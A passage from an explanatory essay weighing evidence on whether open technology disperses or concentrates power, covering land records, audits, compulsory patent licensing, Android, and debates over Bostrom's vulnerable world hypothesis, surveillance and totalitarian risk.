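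Solomon Benjamin and three co-authors (2007) studied the results around Bangalore, where land prices were rising fast. They found that large developers had used the new system to acquire land from small owners, and that bribes had grown as decisions moved from villages to higher offices. In *Open Data: Empowering the Empowered or Effective Data Use for Everyone?* (2011), the Canadian researcher Michael Gurstein concluded from their study that opening data tends to help those who already have money and education, unless governments also provide training, advice and someone to argue the poor person's case. A developer could hire surveyors and lawyers to search the records for gaps and mistakes in poor people's titles. The poor had the same right to search the records but could not afford that help.

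Other evidence about Bhoomi is more favourable. In an early survey by the Public Affairs Centre, a research group in Bangalore, 66 percent of people who had used the old system said they had paid a bribe, compared with 3 percent of kiosk users. Both findings could be true, because the survey covered getting a copy of a record, while Benjamin and his colleagues studied who ended up with the land. Their local case studies included no comparison with similar districts that had kept paper records. Some of the harm they found may have come from centralisation, because the project moved decisions out of the villages at the same time as it made records easier to obtain.

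Brazil provides a much stronger test. In 2003 its federal government began auditing how towns chosen by public lottery had spent federal money, and publishing the results. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared towns whose audits came out before the 2004 mayoral elections with towns whose audits came out afterwards. Because a lottery had set the order, the two groups should have been alike in other ways. Where auditors found two corrupt acts, publishing the audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or about 11 points in towns with a local radio station. In towns with radio, publication raised honest mayors' chances by about 17 points.

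In a later study with Eric Avis, they found that an audit reduced future corruption by about 8 percent, mostly because mayors feared legal punishment rather than losing an election. The audits were public, but they worked because voters could remove mayors and prosecutors could charge them.

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion about newspapers. It compares how much food the governments of 16 Indian states distributed when harvests failed between 1958 and 1992. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with middling newspaper circulation distributed about 1 percent more food, while a state with higher circulation than three-quarters of states distributed over 2 percent more. Newspapers in local languages had the strongest association with food distribution. This evidence is less conclusive than a lottery because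 states with many readers may differ in other ways, though the study adjusts for income and several other differences.

Publication can have the opposite effect where citizens cannot remove their rulers. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) had a Vietnamese news website publish detailed profiles of randomly chosen members of the National Assembly, showing what they had said in debates. In provinces where many people used the internet, members with profiles became less critical of ministers and were less likely to keep their seats than similar members without profiles. The Communist Party vets candidates, so members had more reason to fear displeasing the party than displeasing voters. This result supports Schneier in his dispute with Brin, while the Brazilian audits support Brin.

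### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Orwell's rule that cheap tools help the weak fits encryption best, because even a powerful police force often cannot read a message that a poor person has encrypted for free. It partly fits printing, which helped dissenting preachers and townspeople but also helped princes enrich themselves. Printed guns are cheap, but they helped Myanmar's fighters only briefly. The rule fails for Karnataka's land records, which increased the advantages of people who already had lawyers. Brazil's central government carried out expensive audits, yet these helped voters control their mayors.

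Writers can get almost any answer by choosing among such cases. Historians of printing have tended to choose Germany, where Luther's supporters dominated the press, but Pettegree and Hall, in *The Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the same pattern held elsewhere. A historian who stops in 1525 will also see a different balance from one who continues to the reign of Louis XIV. Disputes that reached court or the newspapers are easier to find than tools that spread without objection, and successful rebels leave more records than those a government caught early. Critics of openness have the same problem, since they can cite an assassination with a printed gun but not one that never happened because the gun failed.

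One remedy is to choose the technologies before looking at the results, as Hariri and Wingender did in their study linking advanced weapons to lasting autocracy. But they listed only military equipment, so they could not test whether cheaper tools in civilian hands had the opposite effect. Nobody has yet done a similar study of such civilian tools.

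## Does sharing a technology break up monopolies?

Patents allow a better test than printed guns or land records. Several times, governments and courts have opened some patents and left similar ones closed, so economists can compare the two groups.

The usual argument for sharing is that it lowers the cost of entering a market. A new firm must pay for the technology and for everything else it needs, such as a factory and a sales force. If the technology becomes free, more firms find it worthwhile to enter, and competition pushes down prices and profit margins.

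In a model devised by the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. The table assumes that the product costs $20 to make, that nobody would pay more than $120 for it, and that a monopolist would earn $100 million over the product's life.

| Firms in the market | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 | $100 million |
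| 2 | $53 | $44 million |
| 3 | $45 | $25 million |
| 5 | $37 | $11 million |
| 6 | $34 | $8 million |

Suppose entry costs $30 million. Two firms enter, and a third stays out because it would earn only $25 million. If patents account for $20 million of the entry cost and become free, five firms can enter, and the price falls from $53 to $37. But if patents account for only $3 million, making them free still leaves an entry cost of $27 million, and the third firm stays out.

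The rest of the entry cost goes on complementary assets, an idea the economist David Teece popularized in 1986. One of his examples was EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. General Electric and other rivals were better at selling to hospitals and servicing the machines, and EMI left the business within a decade.

A newcomer with enough money can build a factory or hire a sales force, but it may have no way to get an asset that the dominant firm owns and will not share. In the example, a newcomer that could reach only a twentieth of the customers would earn at most $5 million, even if no rival competed for them. If its other costs were $10 million, it would stay out of the market even if every patent were free.

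### The Bell patents

In 1956 the American telephone company AT&T controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. AT&T's operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which had over 90 percent of the market. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had invented the transistor. People called the group the Bell System.

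The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against this. In January 1956 the government and AT&T agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric, but Bell had to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

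Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied what other inventors did after the decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Applicants for new patents still had to cite any Bell patents they built on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The study compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by year, technical field and earlier citations.

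The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, other companies cited the Bell patents about 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. The difference disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Across all 7,820 patents, this comes to roughly 1,000 extra citations. According to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the extra patents were worth up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because it assumes nobody would have made these inventions without the free licences.

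Newcomers, meaning people and companies that had started patenting within the past ten years and had few patents, accounted for about 70 percent of the total rise in citations. They cited Bell's patents 32 percent more, while everyone else cited them about 6 percent more, an increase that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales and given discounts to companies that licensed their own patents in return, but new companies had few patents to offer.

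A general boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the rise in citations of Bell's patents. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licences from Bell, so the decree did not cover them, and they did not start citing its patents more. Former Bell employees did not cause the rise either, since they cited Bell's patents less than before.

The decree had almost no effect in telephone equipment, the industry the government had sued over. About 42 percent of the patents were most useful there, but nearly all the extra citations came from other industries. Bell's operating companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so a rival could copy Bell's best telephone for free but had hardly anyone to sell it to. As one witness told Congress, "It is rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market for the product. Watzinger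 and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study.

Perhaps less was left to invent in telephone equipment, but Bell's own telephone patenting showed no sign of slowing. The case is less clear evidence about private power because Bell was a regulated monopoly. A libertarian could argue that a firm without government protection would have found it harder to keep rivals away from its customers.

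Rivals entered the telephone business after regulators and courts loosened Bell's control over the complementary assets. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission allowed customers to attach other companies' devices to the network. In 1971 regulators made Bell connect its network to MCI, a competing long-distance company. The break-up that AT&T accepted in 1982 separated the local telephone companies from Western Electric.

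Free patents did more in industries where Bell did not compete. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the 1949 lawsuit had allowed an independent American semiconductor industry to start, and linked Bell's liberal licensing to the growth of Silicon Valley. But Intel later dominated the market for personal-computer processors. Sharing a technology can help new firms enter an industry, but it may not stop one of them from later dominating it.

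### German patents in American hands

A firm may not know how to use a patent even when no rival controls the market. German firms received about 70 percent of the American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In November 1918 Congress authorised the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed 727 chemical patents to 326 American firms between 1919 and 1926.

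*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) divided nearly 129,000 chemical patents into 7,248 narrow fields and compared the 336 fields with at least one licensed patent to the rest. In the fields with licences, American inventors obtained about 20 percent more patents than they otherwise would have. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase. American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and Voena also used the number of patents available for licensing in each field, which the firms had not chosen, and still found an increase.

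The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, because the patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a German gout drug from the confiscated patents. The German company BASF had omitted crucial details of its ammonia-making process from its patent application, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

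Du Pont, already a huge explosives manufacturer, obtained 234 licences. Each was associated with about four times as many new Du Pont patents as a licence that went to another firm. This suggests that firms learned mostly by making the products themselves, although Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited research it was already planning.

The licences may have weakened German control of the American chemical industry, but they also helped one of America's largest companies. German firms quickly returned to the American market in the 1920s, and in 1925 the biggest of them merged to form IG Farben. A count of American patents cannot show whether power in the industry became more or less concentrated.

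### Patents that judges struck down

The Bell and German patents came from unusual times. Courts cancel patents every year, but a patent's value may affect both how hard its owner defends it and how many people build on it, which would make the effect of cancellation hard to isolate. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) avoids this problem by using the fact that a computer randomly assigns three judges to each case at the American appeals court for patents.

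The judges differed widely. One voted against patents in 24 percent of cases and another in 76 percent. If judges voted independently, three like the first would strike down about 15 percent of patents, and three like the second about 86 percent. Two similar patents could therefore have very different chances of surviving, depending on which judges were drawn. Using 1,357 rulings from 1983 to 2008, Galasso and Schankerman estimated that striking down a patent increased later citations to it by about 50 percent on average. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that inventors were doing new work and not just reacting to publicity about the case.

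The whole effect came from small firms building on the patents of large ones. When a large firm lost a patent, small firms' citations of it rose by about 520 percent, though this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 2,500 percent. Striking down a small or medium-sized firm's patent had no clear effect. The effects were large in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but there was no clear effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions.

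Galasso and Schankerman explain why a patent owner and an inventor can fail to agree on a licence even when both could profit from one. Suppose an improvement to a patented invention costs $3 million to develop and is worth either $10 million or $4 million. The inventor knows which, but the patent owner thinks each is equally likely. The inventor would pay a fee of $1 million in either case, but would pay $7 million only if the improvement is worth $10 million. Asking for $7 million still brings the owner more on average, $3.5 million, so the owner asks for that, and nobody develops the improvement if it is worth $4 million. Large firms can often avoid such failures by exchanging licences, but small firms have few patents to exchange.

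The lack of an effect in chemicals seems to conflict with the gains from the German patents. One possible explanation is that American chemical firms had fallen far behind by 1919 and needed access to a whole body of technology. A modern chemical company that loses access to one patent can more easily negotiate for a licence or use an alternative.

All three studies measure invention more directly than power. Economists can count citations in almost any industry, but citations do not show whether customers paid less, a dominant firm lost market share, or its owners had less influence over politicians. The Bell study comes closest to measuring power, because it separates the industry where Bell controlled the customers from industries where it did not.

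### Linux and Android

Software developers often share their work without a court order. Linux is a free operating system, the basic software that runs a computer's other programs. The programmer Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 and released it under the GNU General Public License. The license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its code on the same terms, so no company can improve Linux and then sell it as a closed product.

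The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* credits the free software movement with Linux's success, noting that no large technology company backed it at the start. All of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers now use Linux, as do the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. Large companies now pay many of the people who write Linux, but no single firm controls it. If a supplier raises its prices, a customer can hire another to maintain the same software.

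A new internet company can use Linux on its servers without paying for an operating system, but Linux still has only a small share of desktop computers. An American judge found in 1999 that an "applications barrier to entry" protected Microsoft's Windows, because customers wanted the system with the most programs and programmers wrote for the system with the most customers. Although Linux is free, a few companies dominate cloud computing because they own enormous data centres. They can also run modified versions of Linux on their own servers without publishing the changes, since they are not distributing the software.

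Google's Android, which is based on Linux, runs about 70 percent of the world's smartphones. Google publishes Android's basic code, and anyone can modify it. This made it much cheaper to start selling smartphones, and many manufacturers did. But most phone buyers outside China also want the Google Play app store, which is not part of the open code.

In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had used contracts to protect its search business. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), manufacturers could get the Play Store only if they also installed Google's search app and Chrome browser. To install the Play Store and the search app, they had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. A manufacturer that wanted to try its own version on one phone therefore risked losing the Play Store on all its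 others.

The Commission also objected to payments for not installing rival search services on an agreed range of devices. A lower court annulled that part of the decision in 2022 and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's appeal. It upheld the findings that people tend to keep the apps already on their phones and that Google had not shown that its quality or users' preferences alone explained this.

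Google argued that it needed to stop incompatible versions of Android from spreading, but the courts rejected this defence. A libertarian might add that manufacturers signed the contracts voluntarily and received a valuable system for free. An anti-monopolist would answer that most could not realistically sell phones without the Play Store. The judges found that the contracts were liable to restrict competition, but they did not require the Commission to work out what would have happened without them, so the ruling does not establish how many rivals the contracts kept out.

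The case of Huawei, a Chinese phone maker, suggests that Google's services mattered a great deal. In 2019 the United States restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, so its new phones lost the Play Store and Google's apps. Huawei could still use Android's open code, but its sales outside China fell sharply. In China, where phones do not come with the Play Store, its sales held up until later American restrictions cut off its supply of advanced chips.

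### Why a firm may give away one layer

A company can profit by giving away one product if this increases demand for another that it controls. Suppose a search company earns $60 in advertising from each smartphone over the phone's life. If a paid operating system makes phones more expensive and people buy 100 million fewer of them, the company loses $6 billion. It would gain by giving away an operating system that costs less than $6 billion to develop.

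Giving a product away can also protect a company from other firms. Whoever controls a phone's operating system can choose its default search engine and charge for that position. Evidence in an American antitrust case showed that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Through Android, which it gives away, Google can reach billions of users without depending on Apple or Microsoft.

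Sharing an operating system can therefore reduce concentration among phone manufacturers while strengthening a monopoly in search. The outcome depends on whether the company can link the free product to the one it sells. Google could set conditions because manufacturers needed the Play Store. IBM also promoted a free operating system, Linux, promising in 2000 to spend $1 billion on it, because it made money from servers and consulting. But IBM could not make Linux users buy its servers, so its rivals could profit from the same software. A similar question arises about open-weight AI models, which are free to download but need expensive computing power to run at scale.

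### Does forced sharing reduce later investment?

The main economic objection to compulsory licensing is that companies will invest less if they expect to lose control of what they invent. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would earn $150 million with a patent, but nothing if the government made the company share the invention for free. If the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance of this, the project would earn $120 million on average, so it still goes ahead. At 50 percent, it would earn only $75 million on average, so the company cancels it. When Brazil licensed an HIV drug without Merck's consent in 2007, Merck called this an "expropriation of intellectual property" that would hurt patients who needed new treatments.

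Bell did not cut its research after the 1956 decree. Bell Laboratories grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, although Bell built less on its own earlier patents and shifted its research towards telecommunications. However, this is a weak test of whether forced sharing discourages research, because the decree let Bell charge reasonable royalties on new patents and regulators let it earn a return on its costs. In 1955 Bell also began delaying pending patents, apparently to avoid free licensing by having them issued after the deadline.

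The German companies that lost their American patents had no such protection, and what happened to them is the best evidence against the objection. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, found that the American licensing was associated with a 28 percent rise in invention in Germany. The largest increases were in fields that had previously had little competition, according to a Cato Institute brief on the same research, published under the same title. This fits Arrow's argument that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a firm with rivals. But the United States had taken the patents as enemy property during a war, so German companies had little reason to expect the same to happen every time they invented something useful.

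The evidence that forced sharing discourages investment is stronger when companies must keep sharing whatever they build. In 2012 the economists Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller found that European telephone companies invested less where regulators gave competitors more access to their networks. A company that expects to share a new cable on poor terms can decide not to lay it, but it cannot undo research it has already finished. Governments can reduce this problem by requiring competitors to pay a reasonable royalty or by opening only existing patents, as long as companies believe that governments will not force sharing again whenever an invention succeeds.

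The choice of whether to force sharing is hardest for medicines. Galasso and Schankerman found no clear increase in follow-on drug research when courts struck down patents, and they warn that removing an existing patent is different from never granting one. The main benefit of forced sharing may therefore be cheaper copies of existing drugs. The drawback would be that companies decide not to develop some new drugs, and none of these studies measured how many.

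## Could broad access to destructive technology make concentrated power necessary?

Few people could do serious harm with a telephone patent, so the American government could open Bell's technology without worrying about misuse. Orwell raised a harder case when he imagined an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle. If ordinary people could destroy cities, many might accept a government strong enough to stop their neighbours, even one they would normally fear. Some writers think technology may eventually force people into this choice, while others think the government would be the greater danger.

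### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, since its technology policy has not been especially careful. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

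In his main example, "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stay quiet without telling them why. If the government closed physics departments, the dismissed students would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After the first few explosions, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for having banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight nuclear civil wars.

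The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in that condition now. It has three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
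- Global governance is limited. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power and status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of the population is now about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

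Of the several kinds of vulnerability Bostrom describes, Type-1 is the most relevant to openness. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per use can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a virus in that year, a single release anywhere would kill billions.

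Limiting access would not prevent every disaster Bostrom considers. For example, a weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first could devastate the world even if only two governments had it. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance might make this danger worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.

### Watching everyone in advance

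Bostrom thinks governments could reduce some risks with narrow measures. For instance, they could restrict DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. Those companies would then control everyone else's access to synthetic DNA. But he argues that being able to survive black balls in general would require much stronger policing within countries and much stronger global governance.

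To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI programs examine the recordings as they arrive. If a program detects something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

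If one country refused to take part, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, someone there could release a virus that killed people everywhere. Bostrom therefore thinks some threats would require a global authority that could overrule such a country. Governments might also need to build the system before they knew which threat it would have to stop, because a blogger could explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication.

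Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also discusses the dangers of the remedy. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let a majority suppress unpopular ways of life. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, there might be no one free to show that another system worked better. Even an unused surveillance system would offer "turnkey totalitarianism" to whoever later gained control of it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, but leaves open how well this would work.

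He concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. But its strength also depends on how likely a powerful government would be to use its power for the intended purpose, and his critics doubt that it would.

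### Little Brothers and the AI Leviathan

Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the website Lawfare, and the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum think individuals are already gaining dangerous powers. Wittes opened his 2010 essay *Innovation's Darker Future* with a scenario in which a graduate student secretly recreates smallpox in a university laboratory in 2025. No such attack happened that year, but a single year without one is weak evidence about a rare event.

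Wittes and Blum, in *The Future of Violence* (2015), ask how to govern a world "in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". They focus on networked computers, biotechnology and robotics. Their argument starts from the social contract, the idea that people give up some liberty to a state, which Thomas Hobbes called Leviathan, in return for protection. They argue that a state that can no longer protect people will lose its legitimacy, so governments must expand their security efforts.

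*The Future of Violence* supports giving governments more surveillance powers but rejects the idea that security always reduces liberty. According to American University's *Book Review*, the book gives the example of airport screening, which is intrusive but lets people travel safely. The book also calls for manufacturers to build in safety features and for software companies to bear some liability for the harm their products allow. Cameron Pringle, reviewing the book for a US Air Force journal, expects that people who fear "little brother" more than Big Brother may tolerate more powerful police.

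*Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket ...*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the book's thought experiment about billions of people carrying nuclear weapons in their pockets, and accuses Washington centrists of a "distrust bordering on panic" towards the spread of technology. It mocks the thought experiment without answering it, though the thought experiment does not show that any real technology gives ordinary people such power.

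Samuel Hammond, who had supported Cowen's state capacity libertarianism, makes a more political argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He compares AI, which can extract private information from signals that used to reveal little, to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. If everyone could suddenly buy these glasses, people could give up on privacy, shield their homes and bodies, or have the government inspect everyone's glasses. He doubts that they would just agree not to use them, because each person gains from having a pair whatever others do.

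Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, but he thinks a few attackers can lead governments to restrict everyone. In September 2001, 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, about one in 100,000 Americans. The government responded with new surveillance powers and airport controls, many of which remain. Hammond considers this an overreaction, and cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 more road deaths over the next twelve months. Wittes and Blum use airport screening to show that security can support liberty, but if Hammond is right, it also shows how fear can lead to excessive controls.

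Hammond concludes that people who release dangerous AI capabilities faster than others can build defences may hasten the "AI Leviathan" they fear. This could happen after an attack far smaller than Bostrom's threshold. Hammond is predicting how frightened people would behave, which does not show that surveillance would be justified. The prediction is also uncertain, because Americans have tolerated far more deaths from ordinary guns without accepting comparable controls. This suggests that the number of deaths matters less than how new and frightening an attack is.

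Hammond does not want to stop AI development. He considers open-source models an essential check on a government or a few large companies monopolising AI, and he hopes faster progress in defensive AI will reduce the need for policing. He thinks liberal democracy could fail through mass surveillance or state collapse. In *AGI, governments, and free societies* (2025), Bullock, Hammond and Krier call these outcomes a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan".

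### How the answer depends on unmeasured rates

The following calculation uses illustrative numbers to compare the risks from attackers and from governments. Suppose a million people have the means to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a one in ten million chance of succeeding in any year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 9.5 percent. Over 50 years it is about 99 percent. The table shows how the result changes with each person's yearly chance.

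| Each person's yearly chance | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 99% |
| 1 in 200 million | 0.5% | 22% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 5% |

Now suppose a surveillance state has a 0.5 percent chance of turning despotic each year, which adds up to 22 percent over 50 years. If surveillance reduces the annual chance of a successful attack a hundredfold, from the top row to the bottom one, the chance of an attack over those 50 years falls from 99 percent to 5 percent. Many people would accept a 22 percent chance of despotism in exchange for that reduction.

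But suppose vaccines or other defences have already made attacks a hundred times less likely to succeed. Surveillance can then remove at most the remaining 5 percent risk of a successful attack, while adding a 22 percent risk of despotism. Surveillance would be worthwhile only if an attack were at least four and a half times as bad as despotism. The two risks are equal when each person's yearly chance of carrying out a successful attack is about one in 200 million, and nobody can say whether the true figure for any future technology is above or below that.

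It would take a very long time to settle this from experience. If 50 years passed without an attack, the usual 95 percent confidence limit would still allow a yearly chance of up to about 5.8 percent. At that rate, the chance of an attack in the next 50 years would be 95 percent. The risk of despotism is no easier to measure. Historians can count the democracies that have collapsed, but none of those democracies could record everything its citizens did.

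The calculation also assumes that the risk each year is independent of the risk in other years. Suppose instead that one person in a million is permanently willing to attack, and that such a person has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year. The chance of an attack in the first year is still 9.5 percent. But there is a 37 percent chance that a group of a million contains no such person, so if the same people keep the technology for 50 years, the chance of an attack is about 63 percent instead of 99 percent. In reality, new people would gain access and others would become willing to attack, which would raise the 50-year chance again.

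The size of each attack matters too. In the top row, the expected number of successful attacks over 50 years is about five. If each killed a million people, the death toll would be unprecedented for peacetime terrorism, but it would be less than half a percent of the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's threshold. The 99 percent figure is therefore a chance of devastation in his sense only if a single attack can do enough damage to meet that threshold.

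### Would faster progress find antidotes?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that the best protection may be to develop technology faster, because some inventions protect against the dangers of others. Surveillance might stop a bioterrorist, but so might cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems. Even easily made nuclear weapons would do less damage if people lived far apart or in blast-resistant buildings.

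He first considers an urn with one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. If people draw one at a time, there is a 50 percent chance that the black ball comes out first. If they draw both together, they are safe. He therefore favours having many people work on many technologies at once.

This advantage almost disappears in a large urn. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, including one black ball and its only antidote, and people draw ten at a time at random. The chance that both come out in the same draw is 9 in 999, so the chance that the black ball comes out first falls only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. Adding antidotes helps much more. If there are five and any one would work, the chance that the black ball comes out before any of them is about one in six. Real inventors can also improve the odds by looking for defences against threats they already know about.

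Tabarrok's argument for speed is stronger. If a weapon appears 20 years before its antidote, doubling the pace of all research shortens the wait to 10 years. With a 9.5 percent yearly chance of attack, this lowers the chance of an attack during the wait from 86 percent to 63 percent. But faster research does not shorten every delay. After scientists discover a vaccine, factories still have to make billions of doses and health workers have to deliver them. A weapon that causes devastation on its first use might leave no time to develop, make or deliver an antidote.

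Tabarrok openly assumes that every black ball has an antidote and that a world with every possible technology would be safe. If both are true, progress must eventually lead to safety, though people might not survive until then. He thinks antidotes are almost certain to exist because useful inventions vastly outnumber destructive ones. But useful inventions, however numerous, offer no protection unless one of them counters the destructive one. Bostrom allows that destruction might keep its advantage over defense even at the highest level of technology. Past inventions cannot show whether Tabarrok or Bostrom is right.

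Tabarrok also doubts that regulators could slow down the right technologies. For example, a ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium might stop law-abiding power companies from using it, but not North Korea. His objection is weaker where a dangerous technique has few peaceful uses. He accepts that international agreements and monitoring have helped restrain nuclear weapons, and that more moderate policing of risky technologies could reduce some dangers without a global surveillance state.

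### The record of governments

Tabarrok's other main argument is that governments have committed the worst killings. He notes that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and that Communist China and the Soviet Union together probably killed over 100 million people. He acknowledges that none of these reached Bostrom's 15 percent threshold. Max Borders, in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, also writes that nation-states "hold all the records for mass killing", and objects that nobody can regulate the regulators.

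This history is a good reason to fear a powerful world government, but it is much weaker evidence that individuals with the same means would be less dangerous. No private person has ever had a nuclear arsenal or a large army, so the record mostly shows what governments did when almost no one else had access to the most destructive weapons.

Tabarrok's better argument is that a world government might not want to use its power well. Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes some conflicts trivial to solve, because the authority can simply prohibit destructive uses. But governments don't always do the useful things they can do. Many could tax pollution but subsidise fossil fuels instead. A world government that feared losing power might also suppress harmless inventions and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. It would need powerful AI and perhaps nuclear weapons just to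 do the job Bostrom describes.

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked how long such a government might last. Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life, and Caplan cites estimates that they killed 20 million civilians in the Soviet Union, 25 million under the Nazis and 65 million in Maoist China. Historians dispute some of these figures. He thinks the regimes could have lasted much longer, because terror and the starvation of millions did not bring them down. Stalin and Mao, for example, kept power until they died.

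Caplan argues that these regimes became milder mainly because of who led them next. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao's death. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could try to prevent this by isolating itself, but it would then learn less from abroad and fall behind its rivals. Under a totalitarian world government, officials would have no freer countries to compare their own system with, and stagnation would not threaten the government's rule because it would have no rivals.

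Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000 at 5 percent. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall and 25 percent if it fell to one. Spread evenly over 1,000 years, 25 percent is about 0.03 percent a year, or 1.4 percent over 50 years. This is much lower than the 22 percent in the illustration above, but Caplan counted only regimes that would last a millennium. He offered his figures as guesses to clarify the debate, and wrote for Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect of such a government.

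There has never been a world government, so Caplan had to infer how one would behave from a few regimes that had neighbours. Without rivals to blame or fear, a world government's officials might lose their zeal, or its provinces might break away. He also thought better surveillance alone would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because the main threat to such rule was secret sceptics among the leaders. But he may have underestimated surveillance, since a system that recorded everyone's private conversations might find many of them.

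Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might offer better protection against a totalitarian one. He had also argued that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start as a democracy but could later decay. He also argued that modern communications would prevent a country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the others. This second reply relies on technology spreading quickly, in which case it may also reach people who want to destroy the world.

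Caplan conceded that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action. His advice to prefer moderation therefore depends on the threat being exaggerated. To support that advice, he argued that radical governments often did more harm than cautious ones in twentieth-century campaigns against poverty. But a country can usually recover from acting too slowly against poverty, and it might not recover from a slow response to a virus that could kill billions.

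### How many people want a catastrophe?

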